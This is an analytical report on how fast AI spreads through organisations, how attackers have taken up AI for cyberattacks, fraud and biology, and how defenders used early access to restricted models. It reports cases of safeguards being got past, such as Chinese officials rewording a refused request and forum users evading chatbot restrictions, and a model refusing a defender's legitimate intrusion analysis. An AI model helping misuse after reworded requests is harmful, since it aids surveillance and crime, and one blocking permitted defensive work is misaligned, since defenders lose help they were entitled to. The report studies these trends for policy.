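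Delays may occur even when AI is capable and managers are willing to use it, because some work in the AI industry, such as waiting for a large experiment to finish, takes just as long however well AI writes code. Organisations outside the industry have steps like this too, including clinical trials and building new factories.

Other evidence from AI companies points to a larger effect. Patel reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's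 recent gains.

Kavukcuoglu's remark is hard to reconcile with the October report. The two may be about different things, since a laboratory can release models more often without improving them any faster overall. METR's result is probably better evidence than an interview with a chief executive, because it comes from outside evaluators with access to the company.

### Capability overhang

A capability overhang is the gap between what available AI systems can do and what people and organisations use them for. In the model, it equals c − o when c is larger than o, and zero otherwise. If Patel was right in 2025, much of the apparent overhang didn't exist, because models that did well in tests couldn't do the jobs. If organisations are the obstacle and models keep improving, the overhang grows every year.

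The slower most people are to adopt AI, the further ahead a fast adopter can get. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's view that slow adoption provides time to adapt. Fast technical progress widens the gap. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every T months, and the typical user is d months behind the first adopter, then the first adopter's AI can handle tasks 2^(d/T) times as long.

| Doubling time | Typical user one year behind | Typical user two years behind |
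| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 1.8 times as long | 3.3 times as long |
| 7 months | 3.3 times as long | 10.8 times as long |

Doubling the speed of technical progress has the same effect here as doubling the typical user's delay. A task 11 times as long isn't necessarily worth 11 times as much, so the table probably overstates the commercial advantage. The advantage disappears if progress stops, because the typical user then catches up.

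Spending on AI already varies enormously. Patel reports that in the summer of 2026, the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from each using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. The median large American company in the survey of finance executives expected to spend $258 per employee over the year, so each of these researchers used about 27 times that annual sum in a day. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI supplies its own AI and these were its heaviest users.

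Early adopters may also find it easier to stay ahead. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines companies' use of ChatGPT, concludes that diffusion may at first reinforce existing differences between firms. Competition for computing power could have a similar effect. The analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies that get the most out of AI can also pay the most for computing power, they can outbid slower users who need it to catch up.

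### Could adoption become sudden?

A large overhang could make later adoption sudden, because much of the technical work would already be done when the obstacle to adoption disappeared. How likely this is depends on the obstacle.

If unreliable AI causes the delay, steady improvement can have an abrupt effect on adoption. In a job with 20 steps that all have to go right, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. A company might reasonably refuse to use the 95% system and rush to buy the 99.9% one. Every other company could buy it on the same day, so many might adopt it at once.

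If organisations cause the delay, adoption is more likely to be spread out over time, because each company has its own old databases and contracts to deal with. But a regulator could remove an obstacle for a whole industry in one decision, and companies might hurry if a competitor showed large savings.

Sarma and colleagues describe another possibility, in which highly capable AI solves its own deployment problems by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. The two causes would then partly overlap, because better AI would raise o as well as c. For instance, an AI system might rewrite the software that connects it to a 1980s database. It would have more trouble overcoming public opposition or a law that requires a human signature.

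The surge in factory productivity that eventually followed electrification took ten years, and many of the gains required new buildings. Office work needs less construction, so a catch-up with AI could be faster, but companies like General Motors would still need different suppliers.

Sudden adoption would undermine the argument that slow diffusion gives society time to adapt. People would have many years with few harms to learn from, then a great deal of change at once. Its one advantage would be that slow defenders might finally catch up with attackers.

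### Telling the causes apart

Sarma and colleagues doubt that more adoption and productivity figures will settle how fast AI will spread, because both sides can explain the existing figures. They think it may be necessary to see how well more capable systems cope with the obstacles. People's impressions don't help much either. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

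A more useful test would compare old companies with start-ups that do the same work but have no old systems or habits to change. Researchers would measure how much of the finished work AI does at each company, before and after a much better model comes out. The table gives invented results for the two extreme cases.

| Main obstacle | Old companies, before and after | Start-ups, before and after |
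| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable AI | 5%, then 15% | 6%, then 17% |
| Organisations | 5%, then 6% | 20%, then 40% |

If AI causes the delay, start-ups and old companies get stuck at about the same point, and a better model helps both. If organisations cause the delay, start-ups are well ahead from the beginning, and a better model does little for the old companies.

Researchers would have to compare firms doing similar work, since a start-up insurer might accept only simple claims and leave the difficult ones to its older rivals. The test also works poorly in medicine and law, where a start-up needs the same licences as everyone else. In those fields, researchers would do better to compare places with different rules. If an AI system prescribes acne treatments safely in Utah for several years while doctors elsewhere still have to sign every prescription, the rules are the obstacle. The AI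 is the obstacle if Utah's doctors keep having to correct it.

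## How quickly attackers have taken up AI

If slow diffusion does not delay misuse, attackers should start using a new AI capability soon after it appears, and harm should follow quickly. Testing this requires three dates for each kind of misuse: when the capability appeared, when someone first documented attackers using it, and when the harm became measurable.

| Kind of misuse | Capability appeared | First documented use | Harm became measurable |
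| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large cyberattacks run mostly by an AI agent | February 2025 | November 2025 | In individual cases from November 2025, but not in total attacks by September 2026 |
| Fraud and impersonation | November 2022 | Early 2023 | 2025 losses, published in April 2026 |
| Biological weapons | 2025, when AI companies could no longer rule it out | Research with possible weapons uses, May 2026 | No documented attack |

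The first attackers began using new AI tools for cyberattacks and fraud within months, but the harm took much longer to show in overall figures, if it has shown at all. First use probably predates the first documented case, because a case is documented only once someone detects it. The documented dates therefore show roughly how long the fastest attackers took, and typical criminals may take much longer.

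### An espionage campaign and what followed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and the agent carried out most stages of the intrusions itself. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk attackers used at least as many techniques. The group stood out because it had linked the steps so that the AI could work through them without waiting for a person.

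Anthropic had released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, so the attackers took at most nine months to start using it. That is fast, but some legitimate programmers presumably used it on the first day. The campaign shows that little delayed these attackers, but it doesn't show that they adopted the tool faster than everyone else.

Researchers also disagree about how much the AI contributed. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, point out that the AI mostly ran existing, freely available tools on a larger scale, and cite a rebuttal suggesting that it often failed. A high failure rate is a good reason to doubt that AI had replaced skilled hackers, but the group may still have found it useful, since attackers can tolerate many failures.

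Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the latest cases, which the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concludes that the way of working it saw in the November campaign has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. Criminals with suspected links to the extortion collective ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

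The activist's campaign came only about half a year after the November disclosure. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they aren't evidence of how common such attackers are. Working alone also doesn't make someone an amateur, and this activist had built specialised software for the campaign. A separate group, which targeted roughly 50 organisations, included two undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company. The cases are good evidence that AI lets a few capable people do the work of a larger team, but much weaker evidence that it turns beginners into serious attackers.

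Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that year to 56.1% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. To explain all of it, Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk attacker relative to a low-risk one would have had to rise to about two and a half times its earlier level in six months, because the ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts went from 0.50 to 1.28. That seems like a large improvement for six months, so the rise is probably at least partly real.

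Most of these attackers still used AI for preparation. About 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network after breaking in. Attackers, like office workers, seem to use AI more widely than deeply. The sample can't show what share of attackers use AI, though, because it leaves out attackers who don't use AI or who use another company's model.

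### Government agencies adopt AI like other offices

State hackers and police have money and staff, but they also have to fit AI into an organisation with supervisors, report templates and colleagues to train. Anthropic describes three linked cases from China's local security services in which people used Claude to monitor dissidents and others with grievances against the government. A police academy student produced reports one prompt at a time. A municipal cyber police unit had automated its daily reports. A state security bureau had gone further and written a manual so that other staff could use its workflow.

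This is how new tools ordinarily spread in an organisation, from one person's experiment to an official procedure. There is no obvious reason why this would happen much faster in a police bureau than in an insurance company. The bureau may well face fewer legal obstacles, but it still has to train people.

AI can sometimes spare a state the slow work of recruiting a large software team. Anthropic found that one person, probably an independent consultant, had used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards in the country. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't disable the finished platform because it ran on local models.

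### What criminals discuss among themselves

Studies of criminal forums give a very different impression from the AI companies' cases. Hughes and colleagues found 97,895 AI-related discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 in a large archive of posts. They read about 3,200 closely and later added data up to July 2026. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Skilled users saved time on routine programming, while beginners got little from AI that they couldn't already get from ready-made scripts.

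One explanation is that a lack of technical skill seldom held criminal businesses back. They also have to find customers, move money and avoid bans, with no outside investors and with the police trying to close them down. Criminals who sell services to one another therefore face organisational friction too. Since January 2026, forum users have complained that they can finish a software project with AI but can't make money from it.

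These users took up Claude for programming in large numbers from January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate software developers. If that is typical, ordinary cybercriminals adopt AI about as quickly as one of the fastest legitimate professions. They would still be well ahead of hospitals and water companies, but they don't seem especially able to adopt AI before everyone else.

Safeguards also slowed attackers down. By late 2024, forum users were struggling to get around the main chatbots' restrictions, and most methods stopped working within days. Some people sold chatbots supposedly adapted for crime, but the apparent developers of one admitted it was just an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards can make crime more expensive even when determined people get past them.

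They also argue that if AI were transforming cybercrime, someone would be selling AI-based criminal tools on the forums, and they found no serious ones. This is reasonable, but less convincing when mainstream AI services already meet criminals' needs. People who asked for criminal tools were often advised to use a mainstream service. There was an active trade in accounts for those services, and Anthropic found criminal groups whose sole aim was to steal access to AI and sell it. The expected market may therefore exist, but for access to AI rather than for criminal versions of it.

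#### Lags within fraud

Fraud involves several jobs, and the people who do them may adopt AI at different speeds. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum. Only 0.30% mentioned AI. The share was 1.04% in the hacking community, 0.05% in the bank fraud community and 0.04% in the money laundering community. The bank fraud community first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the money laundering community first did so after 27 months.

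The first lag rests on only three mentions and the second on five. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months after ChatGPT's release, all of them would come after the first 18 months about 15% of the time, so the first lag could easily be chance. The second is harder to explain that way, since five random mentions would all come after month 27 only about 0.2% of the time. But all five were comments and may have come from a single conversation, in which case their timing would not be independent.

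Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the people who carry out frauds are adopting AI late, have little use for it, or use it without discussing it in public. Their best-supported finding is that interest in AI is concentrated among people who build tools, which fits what Hughes and colleagues saw.

### No matching rise in attacks

In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the most advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reported that by late September, nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate of patching. Experts still hadn't observed one in November.

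A few weeks before Martin's September report, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers were already using AI to move faster than modern defences could handle, according to *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries* (Jones, 2026). The company may see attacks that others miss, but it also sells defences, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its claim therefore needs stronger support than the same claim from someone with nothing to sell.

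Both could also be right, because harm can rise while the number of attacks stays level if AI makes each attack faster and more damaging. Anthropic looks at whether AI increases an attack's speed, scale or depth. In one of its ShinyHunters cases, criminals went from first access to mass theft within hours.

Even before AI, attackers also had more weaknesses available to them than they could exploit, so finding more may not help them much. If a gang can extort only ten companies a month because it has to negotiate with each one and launder the money, finding 1,000 vulnerable companies is little better than finding 100. This explanation fits the forum evidence quite well, but if it is right, attacks could rise sharply once AI takes over the negotiating and laundering.

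The strongest models may not have reached most attackers either. All the cyberattacks Anthropic describes involved its less capable models, and it found no malicious hacking with its most capable ones, Claude Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Restrictions may therefore be delaying attackers' use of the best AI, but Anthropic would also have found no hacking if people who misused those models were better at hiding it.

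### Fraud and impersonation

Slow organisations should delay the use of AI least in fraud, since one person can write a scam message. Someone was advertising a chatbot for illegal activity on the forums in the first quarter of 2023, within about four months of ChatGPT's release. By the second quarter, another user was selling fake nude images of real women for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues consider this kind of harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

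Official loss figures came much later. The FBI first counted AI-related losses separately in its report for 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The delay of more than three years after ChatGPT's release partly reflects when the FBI began counting, so it doesn't show when the losses began.

People reported $20.877 billion in losses to IC3, the FBI's cybercrime complaint centre, of which $893 million came from schemes involving AI, according to PPC Land. These schemes made up about 4.3% of losses and 2.2% of complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, but that was only about 7% of all investment scam losses. IC3's published totals for some other crimes that depend on impersonation, such as romance and confidence scams ($929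 million) and posing as government officials ($797.9 million), don't separate out AI.

Total losses rose by 26%, or about $4.3 billion, in 2025. Even if there were no AI-related losses in 2024 and none of those in 2025 would have happened without AI, AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

The FBI says the AI figures may be too low, and there is a good reason to think so. A victim who gets a fluent email or hears a convincing voice often can't know whether AI produced it. On the other hand, a scammer who used AI might have stolen some of the money anyway. If AI multiplies a scammer's takings by k, and L is the total loss from scams that used it, then

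extra loss due to AI = L × (1 − 1/k)

If the FBI's $893 million covers all losses to scams involving AI, and AI makes scammers 50% more productive, then AI would have added about $300 million in losses. If instead half of all reported losses involved AI, mostly without the victims knowing, and AI made those scammers only 10% more productive, it would have added about $950 million. The official figures are consistent with both cases, so they show that AI-related fraud is substantial but not how much fraud AI has added. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues similarly described AI-related scams as well documented, but said there was limited systematic data on how common and severe they are.

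Some scams also appear to be self-limiting. Forum users complained that potential victims of romance scams had become more suspicious, and that some lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead. If many scammers use the same tool on the same people, each may earn less, even though the public receives far more scam messages.

### Biology

Precautions against AI-assisted biological weapons can't wait until losses have been measured. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models after testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

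Trials with novices can measure this more directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without expertise attempted biology tasks on a computer, either with AI or with ordinary internet access. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, though they were still wrong most of the time. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI; the paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On some tests, novices with AI did about as well as experts or better.

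Someone who can answer questions correctly may still fail in a laboratory because of poor technique. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of practical work. Researchers randomly assigned novices to use AI or only the internet while they attempted five laboratory tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. This design is much better than a question-and-answer test for judging what an amateur could do. But the trial was slow, and companies had released much stronger models by the end of 2026 than the mid-2025 ones it tested.

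The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists. They had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some were doing research that could help either treat disease or make weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm or see the cases as a sign of an imminent attack. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

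Safeguards had mixed results in these cases. They limited one researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a more capable model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour because the request didn't look dangerous enough to block. But the applicant would still have needed funding, a suitable laboratory and staff, so a state programme can remain slow even when AI speeds up the planning.

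Nobody has documented an AI-assisted biological attack, but this is only weak reassurance. Suppose biological attacks normally happened once every 20 years, and AI doubled the rate to once every ten. The chance of seeing none in two years would fall only from about 90% to 82%. Because these attacks are so rare, trials and laboratory records will probably show a change in risk long before attack statistics do.

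### Attackers missing from the records

AI companies can detect misuse only on their own services. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer. Anthropic found one group using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. As safeguards improve, a company may therefore see less misuse partly because attackers have moved elsewhere.

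Forum studies have a different gap because they miss attackers who don't post in public. Hughes and colleagues studied communities anyone could join, so their study missed states and closed criminal groups, which have the most money and the best reasons to keep quiet. Successful criminals may also stop posting once they have a method that works. Discussion of using AI to mass-produce articles fell steadily after an early peak, and the researchers think this may be because people had learned to do it well.

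The company reports and the forum studies conflict less than they seem to, because the companies mostly describe the most capable attackers they caught, while the forums mostly contain discussion among less capable ones. A few groups could be using AI very effectively while thousands of others gain little.

Anthropic, like Palo Alto Networks, has a commercial interest in how people see these threats. A dramatic case can make its models look powerful and its investigators vigilant. Its most believable findings are the ones that embarrass it, such as its admission that Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials but helped after they reworded the request.

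## How defenders have used early access to AI

Some attackers adopt a new AI tool within months, so defenders would benefit from a head start, which is time with a capability before attackers can obtain it. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations several months with a model it didn't plan to release to everyone. How much those organisations repaired in that time is the best evidence so far on whether a head start works.

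### Planning for a head start

The first developer to reach a dangerous AI capability usually spends a great deal on it, and the cost then falls until many people can afford it. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. In her April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should assume the capability will spread and use the buffer to prepare.

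If a capability initially costs C to reach and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, someone with a budget of B can afford it after ln(C/B) / ln(k) years. If C is $100 million, B is $1 million and k is 10, defenders have a buffer of two years. The buffer ends much sooner if another developer pays for the training and publishes an open-weight model, because an attacker then needs only enough computing power to run it.

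*Asymmetry by Design*, from June 2025, is about how to use such a buffer. It proposes "differential access", in which AI developers decide who gets a model according to how dangerous it is and who is asking. They would promote low-risk capabilities widely, limit riskier ones to vetted users, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few. Some defenders would get access even in the strictest case. The proposal has three tiers of defender:

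- Keystone defenders, such as major software suppliers, are critical to everyone else's security and able to use powerful AI safely.
- Low-maturity critical actors, such as many hospitals and water companies, are just as important but lack the staff or money to use it well.
- Lower-criticality force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, matter less as targets, but their work protects others.

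A hospital in the middle tier might never use the strongest model itself. Instead, a trusted operator, perhaps a government, could use the model to carry out a test attack on the hospital's systems and report the weaknesses, which the hospital would still have to fix.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme for sharing it with defenders. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Most of these organisations are keystone defenders. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

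The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. This makes earlier flaw-finding tools a less reassuring precedent, because developers who had used them were still exposed to a better tool.

According to Anthropic, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when it was announced. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. It did not give the total number fixed, although Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual.

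The figures are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The May figures below come from the update and from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November figures come from a dashboard by Anthropic (2026). Most of the candidate bugs await human review.

| Date and severity | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share of reports patched |
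| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May, all | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% |
| 22 May, high or critical | 6,202 | 530 | 75 | 14.2% |
| 2 November, all | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% |

Between the two dates, the share of reports patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Reports rose by 3,491 over that period, while patches rose by 532, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if nobody reported another flaw.

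New reports explain only part of this. By 2 November, the 1,596 reports in the May count were all more than five months old, well past the 90 days the software industry normally allows before publishing a flaw. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, 61% of the reports would still have been open.

The true position is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make quietly. The May total may also have been too high, since Anthropic removed many duplicate reports before the November count (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). But the count covers only patches that maintainers have released, and many users may not have installed them.

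Fixes are delayed mainly while people, many of them volunteers, check the findings and write the patches. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average could include only patches that maintainers had already finished. False alarms are a smaller problem, since outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed.

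Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that outsiders had to trust Anthropic for the details. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that the company hasn't changed the record. This only partly answers the objection, because outsiders can't yet check the findings that remain secret. The same post denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's report that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

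#### Firefox

Mozilla used its access much faster. It fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) attributes the increase to both more capable models and Mozilla's better methods of steering them and filtering out noise. A defender with the same model but without those methods would presumably have fixed fewer bugs.

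#### Who had to wait

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy noted in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that the first partners were mostly information technology companies. Manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, appeared to be missing, although their products run power grids and water plants. Open-source maintainers also risked falling behind, because few can afford to run such an expensive model.

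On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so members were then at most about 0.1% of that number. But many of them supply software to others, and Anthropic thought, for most of the new partners, that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. So choosing suppliers first was a sensible way to use limited access.

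### How long the head start lasted

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an estimate, dated 16 October 2026, that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, that lag means attackers could expect to download an equally capable model between early October and early November. Some partners had a slightly longer head start because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

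Other estimates of the gap are shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of a closed model from February. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

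The gap also depends on the skill being tested. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. It outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But GLM-5.3 trailed both models on a test of building working attacks.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. This was a small version of differential access, and two weeks was probably too short for most defenders to repair much.

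A few months is a short time to keep a capability secret, but it can be long enough to help defenders. Mozilla fixed more than a year's worth of bugs in one month. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in June by arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made restricting Mythos pointless.

### Comparing the head start with the time to patch

Defenders were already falling behind before Mythos. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records of organisations dealing with flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the US agency CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. Another 28 days wouldn't have been enough to close them all, because 9% had no prospect of repair in the near term.

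The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. Abbasi's figures imply that organisations closed about 343 million cases within 28 days in 2025, up 59% from about 216 million the year before, but that the share closed in that time fell because the total number of cases rose by 78%. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. That conclusion needs more caution than the figures do, because his employer, Qualys, sells security software.

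Industrial systems take longer still to patch. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month, and operators in most sectors did so quarterly or less often. Taking a water plant offline for an update can interrupt its service.

Let H be the length of the head start, s the delay before a software supplier gets access, p the time it needs to produce a patch, and d the time its users need to install it. The time to spare is

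H − s − p − d

The table compares a head start of 198 days (six and a half months from 7 April) with one of 122 days (four months). It assumes that a browser maker needs 30 days to write a patch and its users need 14 days to install it. It also assumes that other suppliers take the industry's usual 90 days to write a patch, which offices then install within 11 days and industrial plants within 90.

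| Software | Days needed | To spare with 198 days | To spare with 122 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | 44 | 154 | 78 |
| Office computers | 101 | 97 | 21 |
| Industrial plant, supplier given access in April | 180 | 18 | −58 |
| Industrial plant, supplier given access in June | 236 | −38 | −114 |

The browser maker succeeds whether the head start lasted four months or six and a half, but the difference could decide whether an industrial plant is protected in time. The eight-week wait for access matters as much, because it turns a small margin into a shortfall. The assumptions may also be optimistic, since most open-source maintainers took longer than 90 days.

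Once attackers have an equivalent model, they can use it to look for the flaws that remain. If they found even a tenth of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch, they would have about 446 to choose from.

#### A patch can help attackers

Once a patch is released, defenders need to install it before attackers can compare the old and new code, find the flaw and exploit it. In an Anthropic experiment on Windows patches, Mythos Preview built working attacks for eight flaws within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. Companies typically need seven days to get a Windows patch to 90% of their computers, and often force a restart only on day 11. Most computers could therefore be exposed for six to ten days, although an attacker would still have to turn the working code into a real campaign.

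Open-source developers may have a further problem because their fixes can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working one-click attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Even the defender that made the best use of early access therefore has to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

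For this reason, the US government tightened its patching deadlines in June. Civilian federal agencies must now patch the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. That is a third of the median time in Abbasi's records. The rule takes into account whether a system is on the public internet and whether an attack can run automatically, so agencies can concentrate on a few flaws.

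#### How soon attackers exploit flaws

Published figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to contradict one another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploitation was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. IAPS cites a different series, in which the average time from disclosing a flaw to exploiting it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

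Some of that second fall may come from how people calculate the average. Attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2018, and late attacks raise the average. For a flaw disclosed in March 2026, an April count can include only attacks from the first few weeks. If the series groups flaws by year of disclosure, recent averages will look short even if attackers haven't sped up.

Counting attacks within a fixed period avoids this problem. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 and 194 in the first halves of 2024 and 2025. This is the best evidence that the large number of flaws discovered by AI hasn't yet led to many more quick attacks. VulnCheck warns that evidence of exploitation often appears late, so the 2026 figure may rise.

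There is also some evidence that attacks have become faster. The median time from publishing a flaw to recording its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%.

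The headline figure in that article is less reassuring than it looks, because flaws found with AI seem about as likely to be exploited as any others. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI, or 1.3%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to all newly published ones was 1.4%. Attackers who find a flaw with AI also have no reason to report it, so the 1,061 are mostly defenders' discoveries.

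### When restrictions slow defenders

Limiting access can hold back the people it is meant to help. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the restriction.

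Defenders who relied on the withdrawn models lost access to them for 19 days, about a tenth of a 198-day head start, while anyone could soon download the Chinese model. The loss to Glasswing may have been smaller, because its partners had been working with the earlier Mythos Preview.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported later that month that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

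Safeguards inside a model can have the same effect, as when they stopped Hugging Face from using Anthropic's models to analyse an intrusion. An attacker using an open-weight model faces fewer of these restrictions. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

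Anthropic's solution is to verify security professionals and then block less of their work. It began doing this in the spring, and on 6 October it expanded the scheme to three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. That was six months after the launch, so most professionals outside Glasswing got this wider access when open-weight models were already close behind.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

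Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes a planned British government system that would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to contain or fix them, within limits set by each system's owner, the government or regulators. The agents would share what they learn across organisations and could block a malicious website for the whole country. The NCSC plans to start with government and critical sectors, then move to systems that companies can sell more widely.

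If Cyber Shield worked, it would shorten d, the time to install a repair, which early access to a model does little to change. It would probably work fastest for national measures such as blocking websites, which hospitals and water companies don't have to approve. Repairs inside those organisations are harder. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio doubts that defence can run at machine speed while these organisations depend on old equipment and slow patching. The NCSC admits to "significant delivery challenges".

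Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would deal with the weaknesses a national scanner found. Glasswing's backlog shows that this is a serious question.

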